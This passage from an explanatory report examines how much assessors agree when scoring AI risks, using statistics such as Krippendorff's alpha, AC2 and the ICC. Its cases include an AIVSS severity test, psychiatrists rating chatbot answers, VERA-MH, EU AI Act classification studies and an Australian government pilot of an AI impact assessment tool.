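Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of assessors and with missing scores, so it suits studies in which each assessor sees only some of the cases. It drops any case that only one person scored. For numerical scores, it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes an example with four observers and 12 items, where 7 of the 48 possible scores are missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the five score values are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. In the example of 100 systems, alpha is 0.29 when High is rare and 0.84 when it is common,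 the same as kappa to two decimal places.

AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) calculates its chance agreement by adding up the credits for every possible combination of ratings, multiplying by the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the categories, and dividing by q × (q − 1). AC2 and alpha can differ widely even with the same weights. In *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet (2026) gets 0.48 for AC2 and 0.26 for alpha from six people's ratings of 15 subjects on a five-step scale.

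AC2 also depends on how many bands the scale has, including bands that nobody uses. Suppose that, in the set of 100 systems where High is common, High and Low were neighbouring bands on a five-band scale whose other three bands stayed empty. Each of the eight disagreements would then count as 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94 of an agreement. Observed agreement would be 0.995 and chance agreement 0.469, so AC2 would be 0.99, up from 0.84 on the two-band scale. Alpha and weighted kappa would stay at 0.84, because the extra bands shrink observed and expected disagreement in the same proportion. The gap would be wider in the set where High is rare, with AC2 at 0.99 and alpha still at 0.29.

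### A test of an AI severity score

These differences affect how to read a test of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which builds on CVSS by adding factors specific to AI agents. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used AIVSS in *Beyond the Mandate* to rate threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One person assigned the original scores. The researchers then asked eight people from universities and industry to rate 25 of the threats independently, to see whether they reached the same severity bands.

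Each assessor first practised on two examples that did not count. All eight then rated the same five threats. The researchers split the other 20 into two batches of ten and gave each batch to four assessors, so each assessor rated 15 threats, for 120 ratings in total. Some of the threats were near the boundary between Medium and High.

For each threat, the assessors filled in 11 CVSS metrics and marked ten factors, such as autonomy and memory use, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then calculated the band from these 21 inputs. They averaged the CVSS base score and the sum of the ten factors, both of which run from 0 to 10, and multiplied the result by 0.97 because the attacks had been demonstrated but not yet seen in real use. A score from 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium and one from 7.0 to 8.9 is High.

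| Measure of agreement on bands | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Exact agreement between pairs of assessors | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |
| Match with the original band | 92.5% (111 of 120) | not given |

The last two figures are close, but exact agreement compares the eight assessors with one another, while the 92.5% compares them with the person who set the original scores, who could be wrong.

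Alpha is lower than exact agreement because it corrects for chance. Agreement of 92.3% would produce an alpha of about 0.80 if roughly three-quarters of the ratings fell in one band and the rest in a neighbouring one. AC2 is higher because it makes a smaller correction and because, as Aviv and colleagues warn, quadratic weighting gives substantial credit for neighbouring bands. A split between Medium and High would receive a credit of 0.75 if the weights covered three bands and 0.94 if they covered all five AIVSS bands, from None to Critical. Aviv and colleagues don't say how many bands they used.

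That credit is generous for this purpose, because the researchers used the line between Medium and High to choose which threats to demonstrate. Rating one of those threats Medium would have excluded it, yet the rating would still receive at least three-quarters of full credit.

The researchers correctly predicted that the lower end of AC2's interval would be at least 0.61, but the lower end of alpha's interval was 0.520. They calculated alpha's interval by repeatedly drawing new sets of 25 from the same threats, so its width suggests that a few threats account for much of the disagreement. Both intervals reflect uncertainty about the choice of threats, but neither allows for the choice of assessors, and another eight people might agree less about AIVSS than these eight did. For Krippendorff's example of 12 items, Gwet finds that alpha's interval starts at 0.42 if it covers only new items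 and at 0.31 if it also covers new raters.

Assessors can also agree on the band while disagreeing on the inputs. Suppose two assessors give a threat the same CVSS base score of 6.0, but one assessor's ten factors add up to 2.5 and the other's add up to 8.0. Their final scores are 4.1 and 6.8. Both are Medium, so the assessors count as a perfect match even though they could disagree about more than half of the factors.

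Near the boundary between two ratings, a small difference between assessors can change the rating. In an example from Aviv and colleagues, a threat has a CVSS base score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5, which give a score of 7.2, or High. If an assessor marked one factor half a step lower, the score would be 6.9, or Medium.

The study's agreement figures cover only the bands, although the assessors made 2,520 judgements about inputs (21 for each of 120 ratings). An analysis of each input would show which definitions people read differently. So far, the results support only the conclusion that people given the same description of a threat usually reach the same band when someone else does the arithmetic.

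### Agreement on numerical scores

Sorting scores into bands hides the differences between scores in the same band. To measure agreement on the scores themselves, researchers usually use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases.

Suppose three officials use the city's housing form to score three files, and that the correct totals are somehow known. (Three files are far too few for a real study. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, mention a suggested minimum of 30 varied observations and three raters.)

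| File | First official | Second official | Third official | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 17 | 14 |

A standard analysis splits the variance of the nine scores, a measure of how spread out they are, into three parts. It attributes 14 to differences between files, 7 to some officials scoring higher than others overall, and 6 to everything else. The ICC for a single official is the share that comes from the files:

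ICC for one assessor = 14 ÷ (14 + 7 + 6) = 0.52

If the city averaged the scores of all three officials, their individual differences would partly cancel out, so the last two parts are divided by three:

ICC for the average of three = 14 ÷ (14 + 13 ÷ 3) = 0.76

Both figures are correct, but only the single-rater figure applies if one official will score each file. A paper that reports only the average can make a form look much more reliable than it will be in use. In *Better Together*, a study of a rubric for judging intelligence reports, the ICC was 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. The two-rater figure implies an ICC of about 0.33 for one rater. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, where raters scored AI answers for patient safety, the ICC was 0.25 for one rater and 0.49 for the average of three.

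Researchers must also decide whether it matters that some assessors score higher overall. If the city only wanted to rank its files, it could leave out the 7 points of variance between officials, and the ICC for one official would be 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70. But the housing form has fixed bands, so an official who always scores three points too high will put some files in the wrong band. For the same reason, Geijer and colleagues advise against an ordinary correlation. If one official always scores exactly three points above another, their scores correlate perfectly even though the two never give the same score.

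For repeat scoring by the same person, *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends always using the version of the ICC that requires the scores themselves to match.

The choice of statistic depends mostly on the type of rating and the number of assessors. This table broadly follows the advice of Geijer and colleagues, who suggest reporting more than one statistic.

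| Type of rating | Two assessors | Three or more assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with no order, or only two categories | Cohen's kappa, AC1, alpha | AC1, alpha |
| Ordered bands | Weighted kappa, AC2, alpha | AC2, alpha |
| Numerical scores | ICC, alpha | ICC, alpha |

### Bias and noise

None of these statistics would show that all the officials were wrong in the same direction. In the housing example, the nine scores average 8 and the correct totals average 10. If every official had scored every file two points higher, the ICC would have been the same, but the scores would have been right on average.

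In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate these two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, and noise is the unwanted variation around it. When researchers square the errors before averaging them, the parts add up:

Average squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise has three parts. Some assessors are harsher than others overall, which the book calls level noise. Assessors also react differently to particular cases, which is stable pattern noise. For example, one official may be unusually worried by medical data and another by a weak appeals process. With occasion noise, the same person may score the same case differently on another day because of mood, tiredness or whatever they read just before.

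In the housing example, the average squared error is 12.7. The officials score two points too low on average, so bias accounts for 4. Level noise accounts for 6, since the first official averages 5, the second 8 and the third 11. The remaining 2.7 comes from reactions to particular files. The third official, for instance, is five points above the group's average on file C but only one point above it on file A. (These figures describe only the nine scores in the table. The parts of the ICC are a little different because they are estimates for all the officials who might use the form.)

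A single round of scoring can't show how much of that 2.7 is stable and how much would change from day to day. The third official may always react strongly to files like C, or may have scored it on a bad day. Researchers need repeat scores to tell which. The repeat scores in the Dutch child-welfare study suggest that much of the difference between professionals was stable.

Averaging several assessors' scores reduces noise but not bias. The three officials' average scores for the files are 4, 8 and 12. In this example the noise cancels out completely, but every average is still two points too low. File C should be High, at 14, but its average of 12 puts it in Medium. The city would then skip the outside review, and would be more confident in that decision than if it had asked only one official.

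Measuring bias requires correct scores, which AI risk studies rarely have. A reference score from one expert, as in the AIVSS test, includes that expert's own bias and noise. Noise is easier to measure, because researchers only need several people to score the same cases. Geijer and colleagues point out that alpha does not distinguish systematic from random differences between raters, so a study that uses alpha should also report each assessor's average score to make a harsh assessor easy to spot.

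### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often describe a coefficient's value in words. The most widely used labels come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and 0.81 to 1.00 almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

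The labels were meant for kappa and can mislead when researchers apply them to other coefficients. In the set of 100 systems where High is rare, agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a similar split in real diagnoses of a personality disorder, where one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). The 0.61 threshold in the AIVSS test also comes from the Landis and Koch scale, and Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated it for AC2 with quadratic weights.

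Other fields use different cutoffs. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists' work, treats an alpha below 0.67 as poor and one of 0.80 or more as high. By that standard, the AIVSS test's alpha of 0.802 is only just high, and the lower end of its interval is poor. For the ICC, a common rule calls 0.60 to 0.74 good. But according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, Duwe and Rocque, who studied a tool for predicting reoffending in Minnesota, proposed calling anything below 0.75 poor.

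Duwe and Rocque based their stricter scale on the consequences of disagreement. They compared scores calculated by staff with scores calculated by a computer, and found that the staff-scored version predicted reoffending less well as agreement between staff fell. They estimated that an ICC in the "good" range would lead to more than 1,000 extra classification errors a year among about 8,000 people released from prison.

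A city could set its own standard in a similar way. Its housing form triggers an outside review at 14 points, so the city could count how often two officials scoring the same file disagree about whether it reaches 14, then decide how many missed or unnecessary reviews it will accept.

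## How much do experts disagree when they score AI risks?

Agreement between experts who score the same AI risks ranges from good to barely better than chance. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found poor agreement among three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers to people in distress. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which validates a safety test called VERA-MH, found fairly good agreement among six clinicians who rated how chatbots handled suicide risk. The table below compares these two studies with the test of security controls described earlier and with *Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), in which people sorted AI systems into the EU's legal risk categories.

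| Study | Assessors | What they scored | Rubric | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 single chatbot answers | Eight 5-point scales, such as empathy | ICC 0.27 for one assessor, alpha 0.15 |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 6 clinicians, 3 per case | 90 chatbot conversations | 30 items on specific behaviours | Alpha 0.77 |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | 2 people | 15 security controls in each of two projects | Four written levels per control | Kappa 0.41 to 0.73, depending on weights |
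| Hanif and colleagues | 16 people, 7 with a legal background | 8 short descriptions of AI systems | The draft EU AI Act, with or without a 20-question guide | Alpha 0.09 to 0.44 |

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and heavy drinking, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models answered 90 messages each. The psychiatrists then rated every answer on eight scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. They had a written description of each point on each scale, and before rating they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and some practice ratings.

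With all eight scales pooled, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269. It was below 0.30 on every scale.

| Scale | ICC, one assessor | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
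| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was lowest on boundaries, the scale for how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI's role and advises professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%). Jafari and colleagues stress that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where Psychiatrist A gave a 4, but this is close to C's overall rate and mostly reflects C's strictness.

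Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the paper describes as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. A consistent gap between a lenient and a strict assessor can by itself produce a negative alpha. If one assessor gave every file a 4 and another gave every file a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two files in opposite orders. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, which fits a difference in strictness better than reversed rankings.

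The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some subjects than others. On average, their ratings were 0.598 points from the mean of the three for answers about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). That difference of 0.137 points is fairly small on a 5-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256. The abstract says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement of any category, but the paper's table gives a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

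### Did the psychiatrists hold different principles?

Jafari and colleagues argue that each psychiatrist applied a coherent set of clinical principles, rather than simply misreading the scales. They think further training could not remove the disagreement without making someone give up their principles. They base this on 45- to 60-minute interviews with each psychiatrist after the scoring. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

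The boundaries scale best supports the argument. Expert C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their scores match these standards, which reflect a real disagreement about what a chatbot should tell its users.

However, the wording of the scale allowed both standards. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a referral to professional care where needed. A score of 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". No score fits an answer that has no disclaimer but stays within its role and tells the user to see a doctor. C recalled that only a few answers included the disclaimer, so many of the 360 were probably of this kind. A seems to have scored them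 on the referral and C on the missing disclaimer.

Asking the psychiatrists whether the answer said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional care could show which explanation is right. If they agreed on both facts but still disagreed about whether the answer was good enough, they would be disagreeing about principles.

The harm scores fit the argument less well. The paper's main text treats a high score on the two harm scales as a sign of more harm, and concludes that C saw the answers as more harmful and less therapeutic than the others did. But in the appendix's rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm. By that rubric, C saw less harm in the answers than the other psychiatrists did, despite being the strictest on boundaries and empathy. Either the paper's account of C's outlook is wrong, or C used the harm scales backwards, which would be the kind of misreading that the paper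 says did not cause the disagreement.

The interviews also revealed causes of disagreement other than principles. One was missing facts. B had to imagine who was receiving each answer and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Another was the need to forecast an answer's effects. A pointed out that a reassuring answer might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

The study had only three psychiatrists. They explained their scores after giving them, so some of the principles they described could be rationalisations. None of them scored the same answer twice, so the study can't show whether each person's standards were stable. Different principles probably explain part of the gap between their scores on boundaries, but the case that they explain the gaps on all eight scales is weak.

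### Why did the VERA-MH clinicians agree more?

The VERA-MH clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed a risk of suicide and whether it guided the user to human care. From best to worst, the ratings were Best Practice, Suboptimal (flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone) and High Potential for Harm. Clinicians chose Not Relevant if the user showed no sign of risk. With three clinicians per conversation, this produced 1,350 ratings. Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82. All three clinicians gave the same rating 74.7% of the time, which works out to 83% agreement between pairs.

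When clinicians disagreed, their ratings were often far apart. The most common mismatch was between Best Practice and High Potential for Harm, which accounted for 27.5% of the 229 disagreements between pairs. The scoring rule may contribute to this, because the worst behaviour in a conversation sets the rating for each dimension. If one clinician notices a serious failure that another misses, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

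The choice of statistic does not explain why these clinicians agreed more than the psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues also calculated a pooled alpha of 0.147, so the gap is even wider when both studies use the same family of statistic.

The rubrics are a more likely explanation. The VERA-MH form has 30 items about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts, whereas the psychiatrists had to judge matters of degree, such as how much warmth an answer conveyed. VERA-MH's developers had also settled the question that divided psychiatrists A and C. Their rubric counts failing to remind users that the chatbot is an AI as suboptimal, and a clinician could apply that rule without agreeing with it.

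The cases differed too. The VERA-MH clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns, which gave them more information than a single answer would. The chatbots' behaviour also varied more widely: 31% of ratings were Best Practice, 34% Suboptimal, 24% High Potential for Harm and 12% Not Relevant. In the psychiatrists' study, 20 of the 24 averages in the table above lie between 3.5 and 4.5. When most answers are about equally good, small differences in judgement can make up most of the variation in scores, which lowers the ICC.

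Finally, the two groups of assessors had different backgrounds. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical outlooks. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They were trained on the form and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The initial training or the shared workplace could have raised their agreement, but the feedback doesn't appear to have done so, since alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 over all 90.

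The two studies used different rubrics, cases and assessors, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Researchers could isolate the rubric's effect by having the same clinicians rate the same conversations with both rubrics. The studies also don't establish whose ratings are right. Colleagues at Spring Health might share a mistaken view of what makes a chatbot safe, and any one of the three psychiatrists might judge harm better than the other two.

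### Does a written policy count as a safeguard?

The two assessors in the security study worked from the same files, which came from two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

The 96.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs of scores on a four-level scale are close together anyway. If the assessors had scored at random, using each level as often as they did, they would have come within one level about 68% of the time. The rate of agreement within one level can also be a poor guide to how often assessors agree exactly. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports on the social impacts of AI models. They came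 within one point on 96.2% of 390 items, almost the same as in the security study, but they agreed exactly on 85.4%.

In the published scores for each control, the two security assessors matched exactly on 18 controls, but both gave a 0 on half of those. Of the 21 controls where at least one assessor found some evidence, they agreed on only nine. Seven of their 12 disagreements were between a 0 and a higher score, so they disagreed about whether the project had the safeguard at all.

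Many of these disagreements were over the safeguards mentioned earlier, which the files described but did not confirm. The widest gap was over KServe's scanning for security flaws, which one assessor scored 0 (never scans) and the other scored 2 (scans on a schedule). A project can describe scanning in its documentation without running it automatically on each code change, and the scale doesn't specify which kind of evidence counts.

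Some levels depend on facts that public files are unlikely to contain. For incident response, a score of 1 means there is a draft plan, and a 2 means staff have trained on it. The assessors disagreed on the score for this control in both projects.

Unlike the psychiatrists, the two assessors were similarly strict overall. Both gave vLLM a total score of 12, though they disagreed on four of the 15 controls.

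The authors argue that such differences are unlikely to affect the framework's results much, because nearly all of them are only one level wide. But the framework gives an attack the highest feasibility rating if any core defence against it scores 0, so a difference between 0 and 1 can change the result. The authors did not recalculate the results using the second assessor's scores.

The study also doesn't establish that outsiders can use the framework. The first assessor's scores are identical to those in the paper's main results, so that person was presumably part of the research team. The second assessor worked separately, but the paper doesn't identify this person or state whether they had helped develop the framework.

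### Sorting systems into the EU's risk categories

The EU AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, requires users to be told that some limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are AI, and leaves most others unregulated. Choosing a category for a system therefore means rating its risk, and that rating determines which legal duties apply.

Hanif and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether people choose the same category, although the Act was still a draft when they ran it in 2023. Their 16 participants classified eight systems from descriptions about a sentence long. Four were obvious cases that the draft covered, such as a spam filter. The other four were cases that earlier writers had found difficult, such as a system that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep them driving. Each person classified four of the eight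 systems using only their own reading of the Act, then the remaining four with a 20-question guide that worked much like a decision tree.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Obvious, no guide | Obvious, with guide | Difficult, no guide | Difficult, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background (7 people) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Other background (9 people) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

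The guide raised overall agreement on the obvious cases and lowered it on the difficult ones. This may be because structured questions help people find an answer when the law provides one, but give them more chances to disagree when it doesn't. Among people with a legal background, agreement fell even on the obvious cases. Hanif and colleagues suspect that these participants already classified such systems by intuition and that the guide made their answers diverge.

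The study is too small to establish any of this firmly. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose from 65.6% to 71.9%, only two more correct answers out of 32. Everyone used the guide second, so practice could explain some of the change.

Cases that are hard to classify may be common. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 18% of the systems it examined as high-risk under the draft law. According to Hanif and colleagues, the same study found that about 40% of companies' systems may have no clear category.

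A newer but even smaller test, reported in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), used the final Act. Five experts classified two open-source systems from their documentation. All five rated a hiring tool as high risk. The second system's category depended on a rule about biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical or behavioural traits). Three experts chose high risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two commented that the documentation alone did not support applying that rule, though one of them had chosen high risk.

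Official guidance may narrow some of these gaps. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of high-risk systems from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). Hanif and colleagues' participants had no comparable guidance, so their results may understate how much people would agree today.

### What causes the disagreement?

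The disagreements in these studies have five main causes. A clearer rubric can remove most of the disagreement from the first two in the table, but only some of the disagreement from the other three.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What a clearer rubric can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Assessors understand the question or the scale differently | Remove most of it |
| Different evidence standards | One assessor accepts a written policy and another wants proof of enforcement | Remove most of it, by listing what counts as evidence |
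| Missing facts | Assessors fill the same gap with different assumptions | Set a rule for scoring gaps, but not supply the facts |
| Different forecasts | Assessors agree about the system today but expect different results | Narrow the question, but not remove the uncertainty |
| Different values | Assessors agree on the facts and forecasts but not on what is acceptable | Set a standard for everyone to apply, but not make them believe in it |

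Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, found wording problems in an online questionnaire they built from the final AI Act. They studied how 78 practitioners at one large company used it. Most classified their own systems, so the study doesn't measure agreement, but the researchers watched 11 of the practitioners use the questionnaire. Several misread the question about prohibited practices. It asked what their system was for, and they answered by thinking of ways someone could misuse it. The term "safety component" also caused trouble because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules could choose the wrong category without noticing.

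Better wording can't replace specialist knowledge, though. Of the 67 practitioners who used the questionnaire unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 cited the question of whether other EU product laws require an outside body to check their system. To answer it, they needed to know how roughly 20 laws apply to their product.

Evidence standards are easier to set when assessors can look up the evidence. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into three groups. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least, with a kappa of 0.61, on requirements aimed at risks specific to AI, which took more expert judgement to identify.

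Missing facts are harder to deal with because a rubric can hide them. Assessors using the security framework must score a control as 0 if they find no evidence of it, and those using the Canadian tool described earlier must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Either rule makes assessors agree more often, but their ratings may be no more accurate because they have learned nothing new about the system.

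Some rubrics explicitly require a forecast. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that one of the Act's tests for high-risk systems depends on the probability that a system will cause people significant harm. The psychiatrists also had to estimate probabilities, because their scale for the likelihood of harm used percentages. A score of 4, for example, meant a 1% to 20% chance that the user would act on harmful content. They barely distinguished the likelihood of harm from its severity, and their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.91.

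*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing such estimates with 64 factors that assessors can check. For example, an assessor would check whether anyone had tested for bias and how diverse the affected population was, instead of guessing how likely a biased result is. Assessors would probably agree more often on those facts. But someone still has to decide how much each fact adds to the risk, and Murphy and Matthews have not yet tested whether their factors improve agreement or accuracy.

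The cause of a disagreement is rarely clear from the scores alone. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated how well each extract from technical documents complied with the AI Act. Alpha was 0.651, and it rose to 0.786 when the researchers left out two experts with opposite leanings. The stricter of the two might have wanted more proof, read the scale differently, expected more harm or believed that companies should meet a higher standard. The researchers would need to know each expert's reasons to distinguish these explanations, and the higher alpha doesn't show that the remaining experts were right.

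When assessors disagree because their values differ, a rubric can only move the decision from them to the people who write it. For example, VERA-MH's developers decided that a chatbot should remind users it is an AI. Psychiatrist A could apply that rule and give the same score as C, but the two would still disagree about whether the missing reminder made the answer worse.

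## What happened when Australian agencies tried a draft assessment tool?

From September to November 2024, officials at 21 Australian government agencies tried a draft form for assessing the risks of AI projects. Most found it useful, but many had trouble rating the risks, and the pilot did not test whether their ratings were right. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets policy on how the federal government uses AI, ran the pilot and published its findings as *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases* (2025). It released a revised form two weeks later.

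A government taskforce with staff on loan from 12 agencies had written the draft, and interested agencies had commented on it over several rounds. The agencies in the pilot volunteered. They ranged from very large operational bodies to small specialist ones, and some had not yet introduced any AI tools.

### How the draft worked

The form had 11 sections. In the first two, an official described the AI project, its purpose and its expected benefits. In section 3, the official rated nine risks as Low, Medium or High, including unfair discrimination, privacy problems and damage to public confidence in the government. According to the DTA's *Findings and recommendations*, if all nine ratings were Low, a senior executive could approve the project and end the assessment there. If any rating was Medium or High, the assessment continued through sections 4 to 11, which covered matters such as fairness,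 reliability and accountability and ended with legal and governance reviews.

For each risk, the official chose one of five levels of likelihood and one of five levels of consequence, then looked up the rating for that combination in a grid called a risk matrix. An attachment to the guidance, the DTA's *Risk consequence rating advice*, defined the levels. "Unlikely" meant a probability of 5% to 30%, for example, and discrimination had a Moderate consequence if it led to "noticeable harm to certain individuals, communities, or groups". Only six of the 25 combinations gave a Low rating. A risk with a Moderate consequence was Low only if the official put its probability below 5%.

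Under the DTA's *3. Threshold assessment*, an official who rated a risk Medium could still avoid the longer assessment by changing the project's scope, function or risk controls until every rating was Low.

### What the agencies reported

The DTA interviewed participants in October 2024 and again after the pilot, and it asked for a survey response after each assessment. The DTA's *Context, data and rationale* gives these totals:

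| What agencies reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Assessments | 43 |
| Ended at section 3 | 22 |
| Went beyond section 3 | 14 |
| Length not stated | 7 |
| Projects with a High rating | 2 |
| Survey responses | 23, from 16 agencies |

Ten agencies reported one assessment each, while two agencies accounted for 13 between them. (The report's count by agency adds up to 42 assessments, one fewer than its total.)

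Some of the 14 longer assessments covered projects that agencies had rated Low. In emails that the DTA later released, its staff had encouraged agencies with Low-rated projects to try the full form anyway or to use a hypothetical case.

Agencies had little time for the pilot. The DTA extended it from two months to three, but taking part was voluntary and other work often came first. The tax office planned two assessments but completed only one, according to other emails that the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released.

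The survey results were mostly favourable. The form got 4 out of 5 for usefulness in 57% of responses, though nobody gave it a 5. Officials rated the questions clear or very clear in about 70% of responses, and the guidance helpful or very helpful in 87%. In nearly 90%, they reported completing the form within five working days, but one assessment involved more than 20 officials and took more than 20 working days. In 41% of responses, officials said the assessment had led them to change the project, which is better evidence of practical effect than the usefulness scores.

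About two-thirds of respondents said the form had helped them identify risks that their existing processes would have missed. The DTA gives this result as 65% in a chart and 68% in a table, and labels both as based on 23 responses. Probably 15 people said yes, since 15 out of 23 is 65% and 15 out of 22 is 68%. The chart includes one person who did not answer. The table seems to leave one response out, because it gives exactly 50% for some other questions, which is impossible with 23 responses.

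When it released the report, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) said the extra risks included some relating to fairness, transparency and explainability. It also said the pilot showed that the tool provides "a strong foundation" for assessing AI risks. The survey shows only that most users thought the form helped. Users judged for themselves what their existing processes would have missed, and the DTA does not report checking those judgements.

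### Why officials struggled to rate risk

The risk ratings in section 3 drew more comments and suggestions than any other part of the form. In the survey, 10 of 23 responses (43%) named the risk assessment as particularly challenging. The question in the DTA's *Post-assessment survey questions* was open-ended and did not list sections to choose from, so these respondents raised the problem unprompted, and others may have had the same difficulty without mentioning it. But 13 of the 23 responses were about assessments that ended at section 3, so those respondents had few other sections to name. The 43% therefore can't show that rating risk is harder than, for example, completing the legal review.

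Most people found the questions clear, but many still found this section hard. A question such as "What is the risk of the use of AI unfairly discriminating against individuals?" is easy to understand but hard to answer. Participants told the DTA that the ratings depended too much on an official's own values and background knowledge, and that officials who knew less about AI risks tended to rate them too low or overlook them. The DTA had no reference scores to confirm this.

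The instructions required officials to rate each risk "accounting for any risk mitigations and treatments". This made the task harder because officials had to judge how serious a risk was and how well the safeguards would work, then combine both judgements in one rating.

Suppose two officials use the draft to assess the housing tool from the earlier example. They agree that the tool has a 20% chance of causing discrimination with Moderate consequences, and that all the other risks are Low. Staff will start checking every ranking by hand. The first official expects the checks to reduce the chance to 4%, which makes the risk Low. The second expects them to reduce it only to 10%, which makes it Medium. The officials disagree only about how well these untried checks will work, but the first can finish at section 3 and the second has to complete eight more sections.

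Combining the judgements also makes a Low rating hard to interpret. It could mean that a project is harmless, or that it is dangerous and the official trusts the safeguards. The draft called for a written explanation of each rating and its controls, so a careful executive might have been able to tell the difference. In half the responses in the DTA's table, an approver had asked for more information before approving the assessment. The report does not give the number of ratings that changed as a result.

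Agencies that went beyond section 3 had trouble with the legal review. Their lawyers wanted to know exactly which legal questions they were signing off on, and usually needed at least several weeks to give advice. In one of the released emails, an agency that appears to be Services Australia, which handles welfare payments, objected to having a lawyer certify that a project met all legal requirements. It argued that this was unclear, and that managing legal risk depended on the staff running the project. It suggested asking instead whether those staff had obtained and followed legal advice.

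### What the pilot could not show

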